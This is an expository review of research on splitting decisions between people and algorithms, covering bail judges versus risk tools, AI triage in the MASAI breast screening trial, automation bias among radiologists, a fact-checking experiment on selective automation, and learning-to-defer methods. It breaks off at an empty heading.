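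High-skill judges probably draw on private information. The judges' written reports included facts that the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness, signs of mental illness and a pretrial officer's warning that the defendant might harm someone. Low-skill judges put too much weight on a missing telephone number or an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little on the officer's warnings, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones were more likely to stress mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less likely to stress race and other demographic facts.

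Bail decisions provide the best field evidence that private information can justify overriding an algorithm, but they also show that people seldom use it well. All the judges had the same kind of report, and they generally decided before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so access to extra facts was not enough for them to override well. Unlike Meehl's broken leg, most of these facts are weakly and uncertainly related to the outcome, and a judge who reacts to all of them adds noise to the decisions.

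It is less clear what the high-skill judges knew. Even after the researchers added the extra facts from the reports to their model, it explained hardly any of these judges' advantage over the algorithm, although the estimate is imprecise. The judges may instead have been better at managing risk than at predicting it. They were 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions and 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision, and these measures may prevent misconduct. If so, other judges could gain part of their advantage by learning which conditions to set, and that part would be weak evidence about who should decide on release.

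The judges also differed in how they reacted after hearing the case of someone arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. These cases were rare, and usually a different judge had released the person, so they provided almost no information about the next defendants. Release rates still fell by 5.4 percentage points over the following four shifts. They fell by 5.6 points among low-skill judges and hardly changed among high-skill judges. The drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. Misconduct did not detectably fall, and release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

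Angelova and colleagues interpret this as the availability heuristic, meaning that the violent case makes later defendants seem more dangerous. Albright suggests that it could also be self-protection, because a judge whose court has just been in the news has more to lose from releasing the wrong person. In that case, the judge's prediction has not changed, and better information would not help.

### A trial that favoured the judge

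The algorithm looks much worse in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases, about 40% of those enrolled. In each case a judge chose between cash bail, which requires a deposit, and release on a signature. In a random half of the cases, the judge received scores and a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool that relies on nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history.

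The analysis counts two kinds of error. A missed offence is a release on signature that leads to a new arrest, and unnecessary bail is cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again. Overall loss is

loss = share of missed offences + ℓ × share of unnecessary bail

where ℓ is the harm of one unnecessary bail relative to one missed offence. Unnecessary bail is invisible for the same reason as before, but randomisation offers a way to measure changes in it. The share of people who would stay out of trouble should be the same in both halves of the trial. Each of these people gets either a signature release or unnecessary bail. If the recommendation raises the share of harmless people released by two points, it must therefore lower the share who get unnecessary bail by two points.

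Seeing the algorithm's recommendation made judges agree with it about 6 percentage points more often, but their error rates did not change significantly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on algorithmic tools in pretrial and sentencing decisions and similarly concluded that the tools have a modest effect or none.

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated upper and lower limits for how it would have done. It would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did, with no clear difference in missed offences. The judges were clearly better overall only if one unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one missed offence. Below that ratio, the results are inconclusive, including for anyone who thinks a missed offence is worse than an unnecessary bail. The algorithm was not clearly better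 at any ratio they tested.

Given the same facts, the language model Llama 3 also imposed too much cash bail. Llama 3 is several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

### Why the two studies disagree

The most likely reason is that the two studies test different things. Angelova and colleagues evaluate the algorithm's ranking of defendants, holding the release rate at the judge's level. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluate its recommendations as issued, including how harsh they are. An algorithm can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, suppose 20 of 100 defendants would commit misconduct if released.

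| Who decides | Detained | Missed offences | Detained unnecessarily | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| Algorithm, at the judge's release rate | 20 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Algorithm, at its own harsher cut-off | 40 | 8 | 28 | 36 |

When the algorithm and the judge release the same share of defendants, the algorithm does better whatever the value of ℓ, the harm of an unnecessary detention relative to that of a missed offence. This is because, with the number of detentions fixed, each missed offence it avoids also spares someone an unnecessary detention. At its own cut-off, the algorithm misses fewer offences than the judge but detains twice as many harmless people, so the judge does better whenever ℓ is above 6/14, or about 0.43.

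In the mid-Atlantic city, the algorithm recommended releasing about 84% of defendants and the judges released 83%, so they were about equally harsh overall. In Dane County, the algorithm was usually harsher than the judge when they disagreed. A county like that might do better to keep the algorithm's scores and change the cut-off that turns them into recommendations than to choose between the judge and the current recommendation.

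Other differences probably matter less. The Wisconsin results cover only new arrests, but the mid-Atlantic findings were much the same for new arrests alone. Cash bail is milder than detention, since some people pay and are released. The two places used different algorithms, and Dane County may have had better judges. A trial of under 2,000 cases could also be too small to detect a modest advantage for either side.

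I don't think either the trial or the larger study refutes the other. Most judges in one city were worse than a simple points system at ranking defendants, and in one county a points system with a strict cut-off would have been harder on defendants than the judges were.

### Recommendations as cover

Albright shows that a recommendation does more than give judges information they can use or ignore. Kentucky's judges could already be told whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that they set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but the risk calculation stayed the same. Judges could still require money bail if they gave a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

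The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got bail without money rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Judges already had the predictions, so this suggests that the recommendations had an effect of their own. Some of the rise may have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels before the law required them to consider them. Albright estimates that judges had been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the rest, the recommendation itself increased lenient bail by 30–40% among defendants near the cut-off.

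In a further check, lenient bail also rose by about 15 points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that these people were low-risk, so the label would have given judges no new information.

Her explanation is that the recommendation shields judges from blame. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime looks careless, but less so if the law recommended release. By the same logic, a judge who goes against the recommendation and is wrong should face more blame. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Judges may also have deferred to the legislature, or found it easier not to give a reason.

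Under any of these explanations, a judge can have formal authority and still face strong pressure about how to use it. In a theoretical model by McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), decision-makers can respond too strongly to recommendations, and an algorithm that withholds some of them can lead to better decisions. The Wisconsin data offer only slight support for withholding recommendations. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the best rule would show the recommendation only for defendants who have both high scores and a warning for violence, but this would lower the error rate by just one percentage point.

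In the 2024 version of the paper, Albright reports that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, the two groups had received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, Black defendants were less likely to receive it than white defendants with the same score. Most of this gap arose because judges were free to follow the recommendation to different degrees, and those who saw more Black defendants changed their decisions less. Both groups gained, however, and the study doesn't show that removing judges' discretion would be fairer overall. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, and the more accurate judges tended to be among them.

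### Authority by track record

If one judge in ten improves on the algorithm's decisions and the others make them worse, a court could let only the good judges override it. Their skill seems to last. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves correlated at 0.64 after adjusting for chance. A court could in principle use the earlier cases to decide which judges get discretion later.

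The difficulty is in identifying individuals. The researchers warn that their estimates for single judges are generally too imprecise for this, and a rough calculation shows why. The average judge in the study decided about 610 cases in three and a half years and released about 510 people. With a misconduct rate of 16%, the standard error on that judge's rate is

√(0.16 × 0.84 / 510) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. The typical high-skill judge beats the algorithm by only 1.5 points. To put that advantage two standard errors clear of zero, a judge would need about 2,400 released defendants, which would take some 16 years at the average caseload. This assumes that the algorithm's own rate is known exactly. By then the court would probably have replaced the algorithm, and perhaps the judge.

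A fair record would also require randomly assigned cases, so that judges who take the hardest ones don't look worse. It would have to compare judges at equal release rates, because grading them on defendants' raw misconduct rates would reward them for detaining anyone doubtful. Raw racial gaps are also misleading. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City was due to the disparate impact of release decisions, so a judge graded on the whole gap would also be blamed for the remaining third.

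Judges who lose the discretion to override produce no new overrides to evaluate, so those who had a bad run or have since improved would have no way to show it. Feedback avoids this problem because judges keep their authority. The William T. Grant Foundation describes a study of public report cards on individual judges, which would give figures such as the number of people detained, average cash bail and racial gaps. These figures could inform judges, but they don't measure how accurate their decisions are.

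Evaluating the reasons for overrides may be more workable than evaluating the judges who make them. The 62 judges made about 6,800 overrides. If they had recorded the fact that prompted each one, the city could have pooled the cases and checked whether, say, overrides for mental illness led to better decisions than the algorithm's while those for a missing telephone number did not. It could then have allowed every judge to override for the useful reasons, or added those facts to the algorithm. It would still have learned more from overrides that released people than from those that detained them, because it can't observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

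## Breast cancer screening with AI triage

Errors are easier to count in breast cancer screening than in bail decisions, where a court cannot see how the people it detained would have behaved on release. If radiologists call a woman back, further tests usually show whether she has cancer. If they wrongly clear her, the tumour is often found within a couple of years. A Swedish team has counted both false alarms and missed cancers in a randomised trial of about 106,000 women.

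European programmes normally use double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). They can take a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide jointly whether to recall the woman for tests. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Finding each extra cancer therefore takes about 2,300 extra readings, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

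### How the trial divided the work

The trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those with a score of 10 went to two. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas on the image. Lång and colleagues reported interim results for the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

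| AI score | Radiologists | AI marks | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The 7% of mammograms with a score of 10 contained 85% of the cancers that the radiologists found. Some of this concentration may come from the extra scrutiny, since two people read these images.

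The program allocated the radiologists' attention, but the radiologists kept the authority to recall. Unlike in selective automation, the machine never decided a case alone. It came closest with the highest 1% of scores, where radiologists were told to recall the woman unless the alert was an obvious false positive. They recalled 189 of the 490 women in this group, found cancer in 136 of those recalled, and treated the other alerts, about three in five, as false alarms. The interim report came too early to show how many of the women who were not recalled had cancer.

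### Fewer readings and more cancers found

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported that the AI group needed 44% fewer readings and that its radiologists found cancer at a 29% higher rate. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. These results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the woman's next screening or, if it was her last, within two years.

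| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls of women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom screening catches, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears. The trial randomised 105,934 women, and the analysis excluded 19 of them.

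The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is no more than slightly worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers, given the savings in work. That margin is about one extra interval cancer per 2,800 women. The trial succeeded because the upper end of the confidence interval, 1.18, was just below the limit of 1.20.

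The confidence interval extends from a 35% reduction in interval cancers to an 18% increase, so the result does not establish that they fell. Lund University's news release about the results, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, has the subtitle "Fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group did have 11 fewer interval cancers (82 versus 93), but the standard error of the difference is about √(82 + 93), or 13, so chance could easily account for it.

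The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it is not fully independent of the trial's other results. The sensitivity figures match the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers: 338/420 in the AI group and 262/355 in the other. Randomisation should have given the groups about the same number of tumours, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group. Screening found 76 more cancers in that group, but it had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers found at screening were therefore probably not about to cause symptoms, and either a later screening would have found them or they would never have caused harm.

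Finding more cancers helps patients whose dangerous tumours are caught one screening round earlier, but it also leads to needless treatment of harmless ones. The trial's results are fairly encouraging, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer (cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue). But the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

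MASAI had no AI-only group, so it cannot show whether radiologists and the AI did better together than the AI would have done alone. Gommers told The ASCO Post, in *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, that the study does not support replacing staff, since at least one radiologist still has to read each mammogram. The trial does make a good case against having a second radiologist read every woman's mammogram.

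### When accurate predictions did not help

Radiologists in another experiment did no better on average when they saw an accurate AI's predictions. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. Along with each X-ray, they saw either nothing more, the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both, and the researchers varied this at random. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Because many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of five chest specialists.

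Although the AI saw only the image, it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to them, but their average accuracy did not change significantly. Patient history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. For example, if a patient with a cloudy patch on the lung has no cough, pneumonia becomes less likely and cancer more likely. The advantage from this private information is modest and may be temporary, since the AI lacked patient histories mainly because privacy rules and practical obstacles make them hard to assemble for training.

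The flat average for AI help conceals gains and losses. The predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would not lose accuracy on average from seeing an uncertain prediction. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the losses to the way the radiologists updated their estimates, which they describe with the equation

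log odds of final estimate = *b* × AI's evidence + *d* × log odds of own estimate

The odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. A perfect reasoner would have *b* and *d* equal to 1, and would count the AI's prediction as evidence only to the extent that it added to their own reading of the image. The radiologists had a *b* of 0.26 and a *d* of 0.88, so they gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own, although both were based largely on the same X-ray.

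Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 40% chance of disease, and the AI also estimates 40%. If the AI has picked up only the same shadow, the right answer is still 40%. But a radiologist who forgets the overlap will take the AI's estimate as further evidence of disease, because it is well above 10%. Giving both estimates full weight would raise the radiologist's estimate to 80%, while using the weights from the experiment would raise it to about 53%. Underweighting the AI therefore reduces the error when both rely on the same shadow, but it wastes information when the AI has detected something new.

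Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, unless training can correct these mistakes. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they had the AI's predictions.

In MASAI, by contrast, AI information apparently did help the readers, since replacing two radiologists with one is unlikely by itself to find more cancers. A plausible reason is that Transpara's marks showed radiologists where to look, so they could judge the spot themselves. The chest X-ray program gave only a probability for each condition, which is much harder to check. Neither study tested this explanation, and the studies also differed in the disease, the software and how they established the correct diagnosis.

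### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion even when other evidence, including what one can see, contradicts it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that they were told came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the later ones. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

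| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The figures compare cases where the AI's suggestion was right with cases where it was wrong, so they do not show how well the radiologists would have done on the same cases without AI.

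A later pilot study made that comparison. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, 10 readers judged 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. Their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on the cancers the AI missed, while their specificity rose from 21% to 39% on its false alarms. The readers seem to have been better at dismissing a mark they could inspect than at finding a cancer the AI had not marked.

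Both experiments contained far more AI errors than a clinic would normally see. In the interim MASAI results, radiologists found about one cancer per 5,000 mammograms scored 1 to 7. Someone who trusts a low score will almost always be right, but the rare mistake is a missed cancer. People also tend to overlook rare targets, a tendency psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites research in which computer aids reduced this effect when they were accurate but led to more missed cancers when they were not.

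Lång and colleagues wanted to exploit the bias. They expected low scores to make radiologists raise fewer false alarms and high scores to make them miss fewer cancers. They took the unchanged false-positive rate as a sign that the AI had not misled anyone, but that rate doesn't count cancers that radiologists overlooked because the score was low. The interval cancers are a better check. They make a large increase in missed cancers unlikely, though gains elsewhere could hide some harm among women with low scores.

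Radiologists sometimes defer less to a machine than to a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen.

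Reliance can also grow with use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. Patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have started checking less carefully, and the rate of agreement doesn't show which.

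### Rare and unusual findings

Xiong and colleagues hold that doctors outperform AI on outliers and rare symptoms. The AI's weakness should depend mainly on how rare a condition is in its training data, which can differ from how rare it is in the clinic. Radiologists find breast cancer in only 5 or 6 of every 1,000 women they screen, but Transpara's developers had more than 10,000 annotated cancers to work with.

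Agarwal, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Advantage of Humans versus AI in the Long Tail*, tested the claim that radiologists outperform AI on rare conditions, using 79 chest X-ray findings, most of them uncommon. Their AI program, CheXzero, learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports, so it needed no labelled examples of each disease. They measured how often the program and the radiologists each ranked two patients in the same order as a panel of specialists, with 0.5 equal to guessing. CheXzero averaged 0.67 and the radiologists 0.58. An older program that did need labelled examples covered only 12 of the findings and performed worse on the rarer ones. Part of the supposed human advantage may therefore have come from the limits of training programs on labelled examples.

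This evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of findings. For 45 of the 79 findings, the panel did not think any patient in the sample was more likely than not to have the condition, so the test measured agreement about weak suspicions. Ranking patients is also not enough to diagnose them. Diagnosis requires a cut-off, which is hard to set for a disease with few examples. Some of the conclusions changed when the researchers used a different measure of accuracy.

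Other research gives the claim some support. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* examined a system in which no ophthalmologist reads the images that the AI clears. The system missed more cases of two common eye diseases, and several of the missed cases of macular degeneration had atypical or overlapping features. This retrospective review of the misses suggests that unusual eyes are difficult for the AI, but it cannot show how much better a doctor would do on them.

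Doctors do not automatically do better on difficult cases either. In a randomised trial described by Sánchez, doctors working from written case descriptions scored 76% with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so current models may do better. But a written case leaves out the work of examining the patient and deciding which facts matter. None of these studies compares doctors with a current AI on patients who have confirmed rare diseases, which is the comparison needed to test the claim.

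Unfamiliar conditions can also affect a whole clinic at once. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's mammography program had higher sensitivity than the first human reader on past British mammograms (54% against 44%), but slightly lower specificity. When 12 sites ran the program on new cases, without letting it influence care, the data had shifted enough that the program's threshold needed resetting. A radiologist reading one mammogram at a time would be unlikely to notice such a shift, but someone tracking the program's scores across thousands of women could.

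## Choosing which cases to automate: a fact-checking experiment

Selective automation goes further than MASAI, where a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested it on fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a working paper last revised in August 2026. Two of these economists had also worked on the chest X-ray experiment, whose results suggested giving most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone.

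Participants judged whether statements about facts in Wikipedia were true or false. About 65% were true. Each screen showed a statement, the AI's probability that it was true, a link to a Google search and a slider for the participant's own probability. A figure above 50% counted as "true". Each correct answer earned 35 cents, and more accurate probabilities raised the chance of winning another $20. The researchers measured accuracy and three signs of effort: time taken, clicks on the search link and whether participants said they had used an outside source.

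The AI was GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in 2024, and it had no internet access. The researchers calibrated its predictions so that, for example, about 70% of the statements it gave a 70% chance of being true were true.

In the first stage, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's prediction. The researchers used the results to decide how to divide the work. In the second stage, about 2,000 new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements.

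### Comparing people with the AI at each prediction

Let *x* be the AI's probability that a statement is true. V(*x*) is the probability that a person classifies the statement correctly after seeing *x*. An AI deciding alone would answer "true" when *x* is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below, so it would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The policy follows from comparing the two:

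automate if max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > V(*x*); otherwise give the case to a person

Here are three invented values:

| AI's probability of "true" (*x*) | AI's accuracy alone | People's accuracy, V(*x*) | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 88% | The AI, answering "true" |
| 0.55 | 55% | 64% | A person |
| 0.20 | 80% | 75% | The AI, answering "false" |

If these three kinds of statement were equally common, the AI alone would be right 76.7% of the time, and people who saw its predictions would be right 75.7% of the time. Dividing the work between them would raise accuracy to 79.7%, even though they are almost equally accurate on average.

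A perfect reasoner who could see the AI's prediction would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy it. Automation therefore improves accuracy only where people use the prediction badly. It may also save them time.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. With this assumption, Agarwal and colleagues could use one curve to predict the results of arrangements they had not yet tried. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the actual results. The main error was that people did slightly better without AI help than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people.

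### What the experiment found

In the first stage, people who saw the AI's predictions classified 73.5% of statements correctly, while the AI alone would have classified 73.3% correctly. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, but they did worse than the AI when its probability was below 33% or above 69%. The best policy was to automate the statements in those two ranges and give people the rest, a little under half of the total.

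| Who decides | Accuracy in the second stage |
|---|---|
| People, without AI predictions | 68.9% |
| People, with exact AI predictions | 72.3% |
| People, with one of three levels of AI prediction | 72.5% |
| The AI (calculated, not a separate treatment) | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its prediction | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its prediction | 74.9% |

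The best arrangement beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, a small but real synergy. It also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. Showing people the AI's prediction on the statements they still handled added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. This makes sense, because the AI's predictions on those statements carry little information. Predictions were much more useful when people had to judge every statement.

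People gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own information, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgment rather than because they distrusted the AI. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how participants combined their own evidence with the AI's, and compared this with what a perfect reasoner would do. Correcting the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting the neglect of the AI.

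The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment had the opposite problem. Their main mistake was giving the AI too little weight. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. If so, telling amateurs to trust the AI more would not address their overconfidence in themselves.

Participants also tried less when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its confidence was 50%. This only modestly reduced the quality of their own evidence, mostly on statements that the best policy would automate anyway.

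People add less when the AI is more accurate. The researchers kept the same human curve but replaced GPT-4o's predictions with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which could search the web. Sol alone got 86.4% of statements right. The best policy would send 13.9% of the statements to people, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people saw Sol's predictions and decided every statement themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

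This calculation used no new participants and may overestimate human accuracy. It assumes that people do as well on statements where Sol's confidence is low as on those where GPT-4o's was low, but Sol's low-confidence statements are probably harder. Sol's true accuracy is also probably higher than measured, since 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

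### Chow's rule

The idea of a program that declines to answer when unsure goes back at least to the engineer C. K. Chow, who published the standard rule in 1970. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives it in a general form. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and handing the case to a person costs *c*. If the program's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The program should therefore hand over the case when

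*p* ≤ 1 − *c*

The cost of handing a case to a person, *c*, is expressed as a fraction of the cost of an error, and it has to cover the person's mistakes as well as their time. If the person errs on 15% of cases and their time is worth another 5% of the cost of an error, *c* is 0.2. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this value as an example. With *c* = 0.2, the program answers "yes" when the probability of yes is above 80%, "no" when it is below 20%, and hands over everything in between.

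*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule can stop giving the best trade-off when the program's probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer. Calibrating the probabilities is another remedy, at least for errors that show up in past data.

### Learning to defer

With a fixed *c*, Chow's rule treats the person as equally accurate on every case. As a result, the team can do worse than either the person or the machine alone. Suppose a clinic has 100 blurred scans and 100 sharp ones. The machine is right on 60% of the blurred scans and 90% of the sharp ones, and its confidence matches these figures. The doctor is right on 50% of the blurred scans and 97% of the sharp ones.

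| Who decides | Blurred scans right | Sharp scans right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Doctor alone | 50 | 97 | 147 |
| Chow's rule, using the doctor's average error rate | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| Whoever is better at that kind of scan | 60 | 97 | 157 |

The doctor errs on 26.5% of scans overall, so a designer who ignored the time taken would give the doctor any scan on which the machine's confidence was 73.5% or less. The machine does well on sharp scans and poorly on blurred ones, so it would keep the sharp scans and the doctor would get the blurred ones. Each would then handle the scans on which the other is more accurate.

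Learning to defer fixes this by training the router on both parties' errors. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if only accuracy matters, the program should hand over a case when

probability that the program is right ≤ probability that the human is right on this case

Their method gives the program an extra answer, "defer". The training data must include the human's past answers as well as the correct ones. Training rewards the program for putting more probability on the correct answer in every case, and also for putting more on "defer" in cases the human got right. The program therefore learns to favour deferring on the kinds of case where the human has been reliable and the program has not.

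Training the program and the router together also helps when the program is too simple to learn everything. Mozannar and Sontag imagine a majority group of cases that the expert classifies perfectly and a minority group that the expert does not. A simple program trained on all the cases may do badly on both groups. A program trained to work with the expert can leave the majority to the expert and learn the minority well. The team then performs better, even though the program's accuracy on the whole set might look terrible.

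The human's past answers are an imperfect guide to future ones. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou and Wynn (2026) point out that most earlier methods assume the human's reliability never changes, but people tire. Their router also uses the expert's recent performance, and it outperformed earlier methods on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes a router that learns how accurate a language model is while the system is in use, from human answers that arrive late and only for some cases. A system that automates a whole class of cases loses the evidence of whether it should have, as does a court that stops judges from overriding an algorithm. To get that evidence, the system would have to keep sending a few of those cases to people.

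### Who should do the routing

So far the machine or its designer has decided which cases the person gets. Many people would find it more natural for a person to be in charge and pass work to the machine. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) compared the two arrangements.

In an image-classification experiment, 449 online workers were asked to classify 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals, choosing from ten possible labels for each. Some workers could hand any image to the AI, an image classifier from Google, after learning its overall accuracy. In the opposite arrangement, the AI handed over every image on which its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

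| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that delegated to people | 87.0% |

People who could delegate to the AI did not do significantly better than people who couldn't, and they did worse than the AI alone. When the AI delegated to people, 143 of the 146 pairs did better than the AI alone. The researchers calculated these pairs' results afterwards from the answers of workers who had classified every image, so nobody actually worked for an AI. People who received only the hard images might get tired of them, or might take more care.

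A second experiment, with 453 workers, was designed to find the reason. Explaining a good rule (delegate unless you are certain) raised the share of images that workers handed over from 13% to 34%, so they were not reluctant to use the AI. Accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the system enforced the rule, accuracy reached 77.5%, about the same as the AI alone.

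Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lack metaknowledge, meaning knowledge of what they know. On images that fewer than 70% of people could classify, average certainty had almost no relation to how hard the image was. Certainty was still related to accuracy on the images people kept, which they classified correctly 43% of the time at the lowest level of certainty and 87% at the highest. In a third experiment, showing people the correct answer and the AI's answer after each image did not improve their delegation.

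Contextual information may help more. *On the Effect of Contextual Information on Human Delegation Behavior* (2024) reports that giving it to people who were choosing what to delegate significantly improved their team's performance.

Even a person with perfect self-knowledge would have trouble choosing which cases to give the machine, because cases that need different treatment can look the same to them. A driver deciding whether to switch on an automated system, for example, may not know about a hidden driveway ahead. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem mathematically and concludes that a designer should build the machine for the cases people will actually hand over. If users never let an AI agent book their business trips, it should be as good as possible at booking personal trips, even if that makes it worse overall.

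If the machine chooses which cases to decide alone, people can't correct it in those cases when they know something important that it doesn't. This hardly mattered in the fact-checking experiment. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best possible combination of people's reports and the AI's predictions on every statement would have been right 75.3% of the time, against 74.9% for the best policy they tested. But the participants were looking up public facts, so they had little private information to add. More could be lost in a bail court or a clinic, where people may have more of it.

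### Confident errors on novel cases

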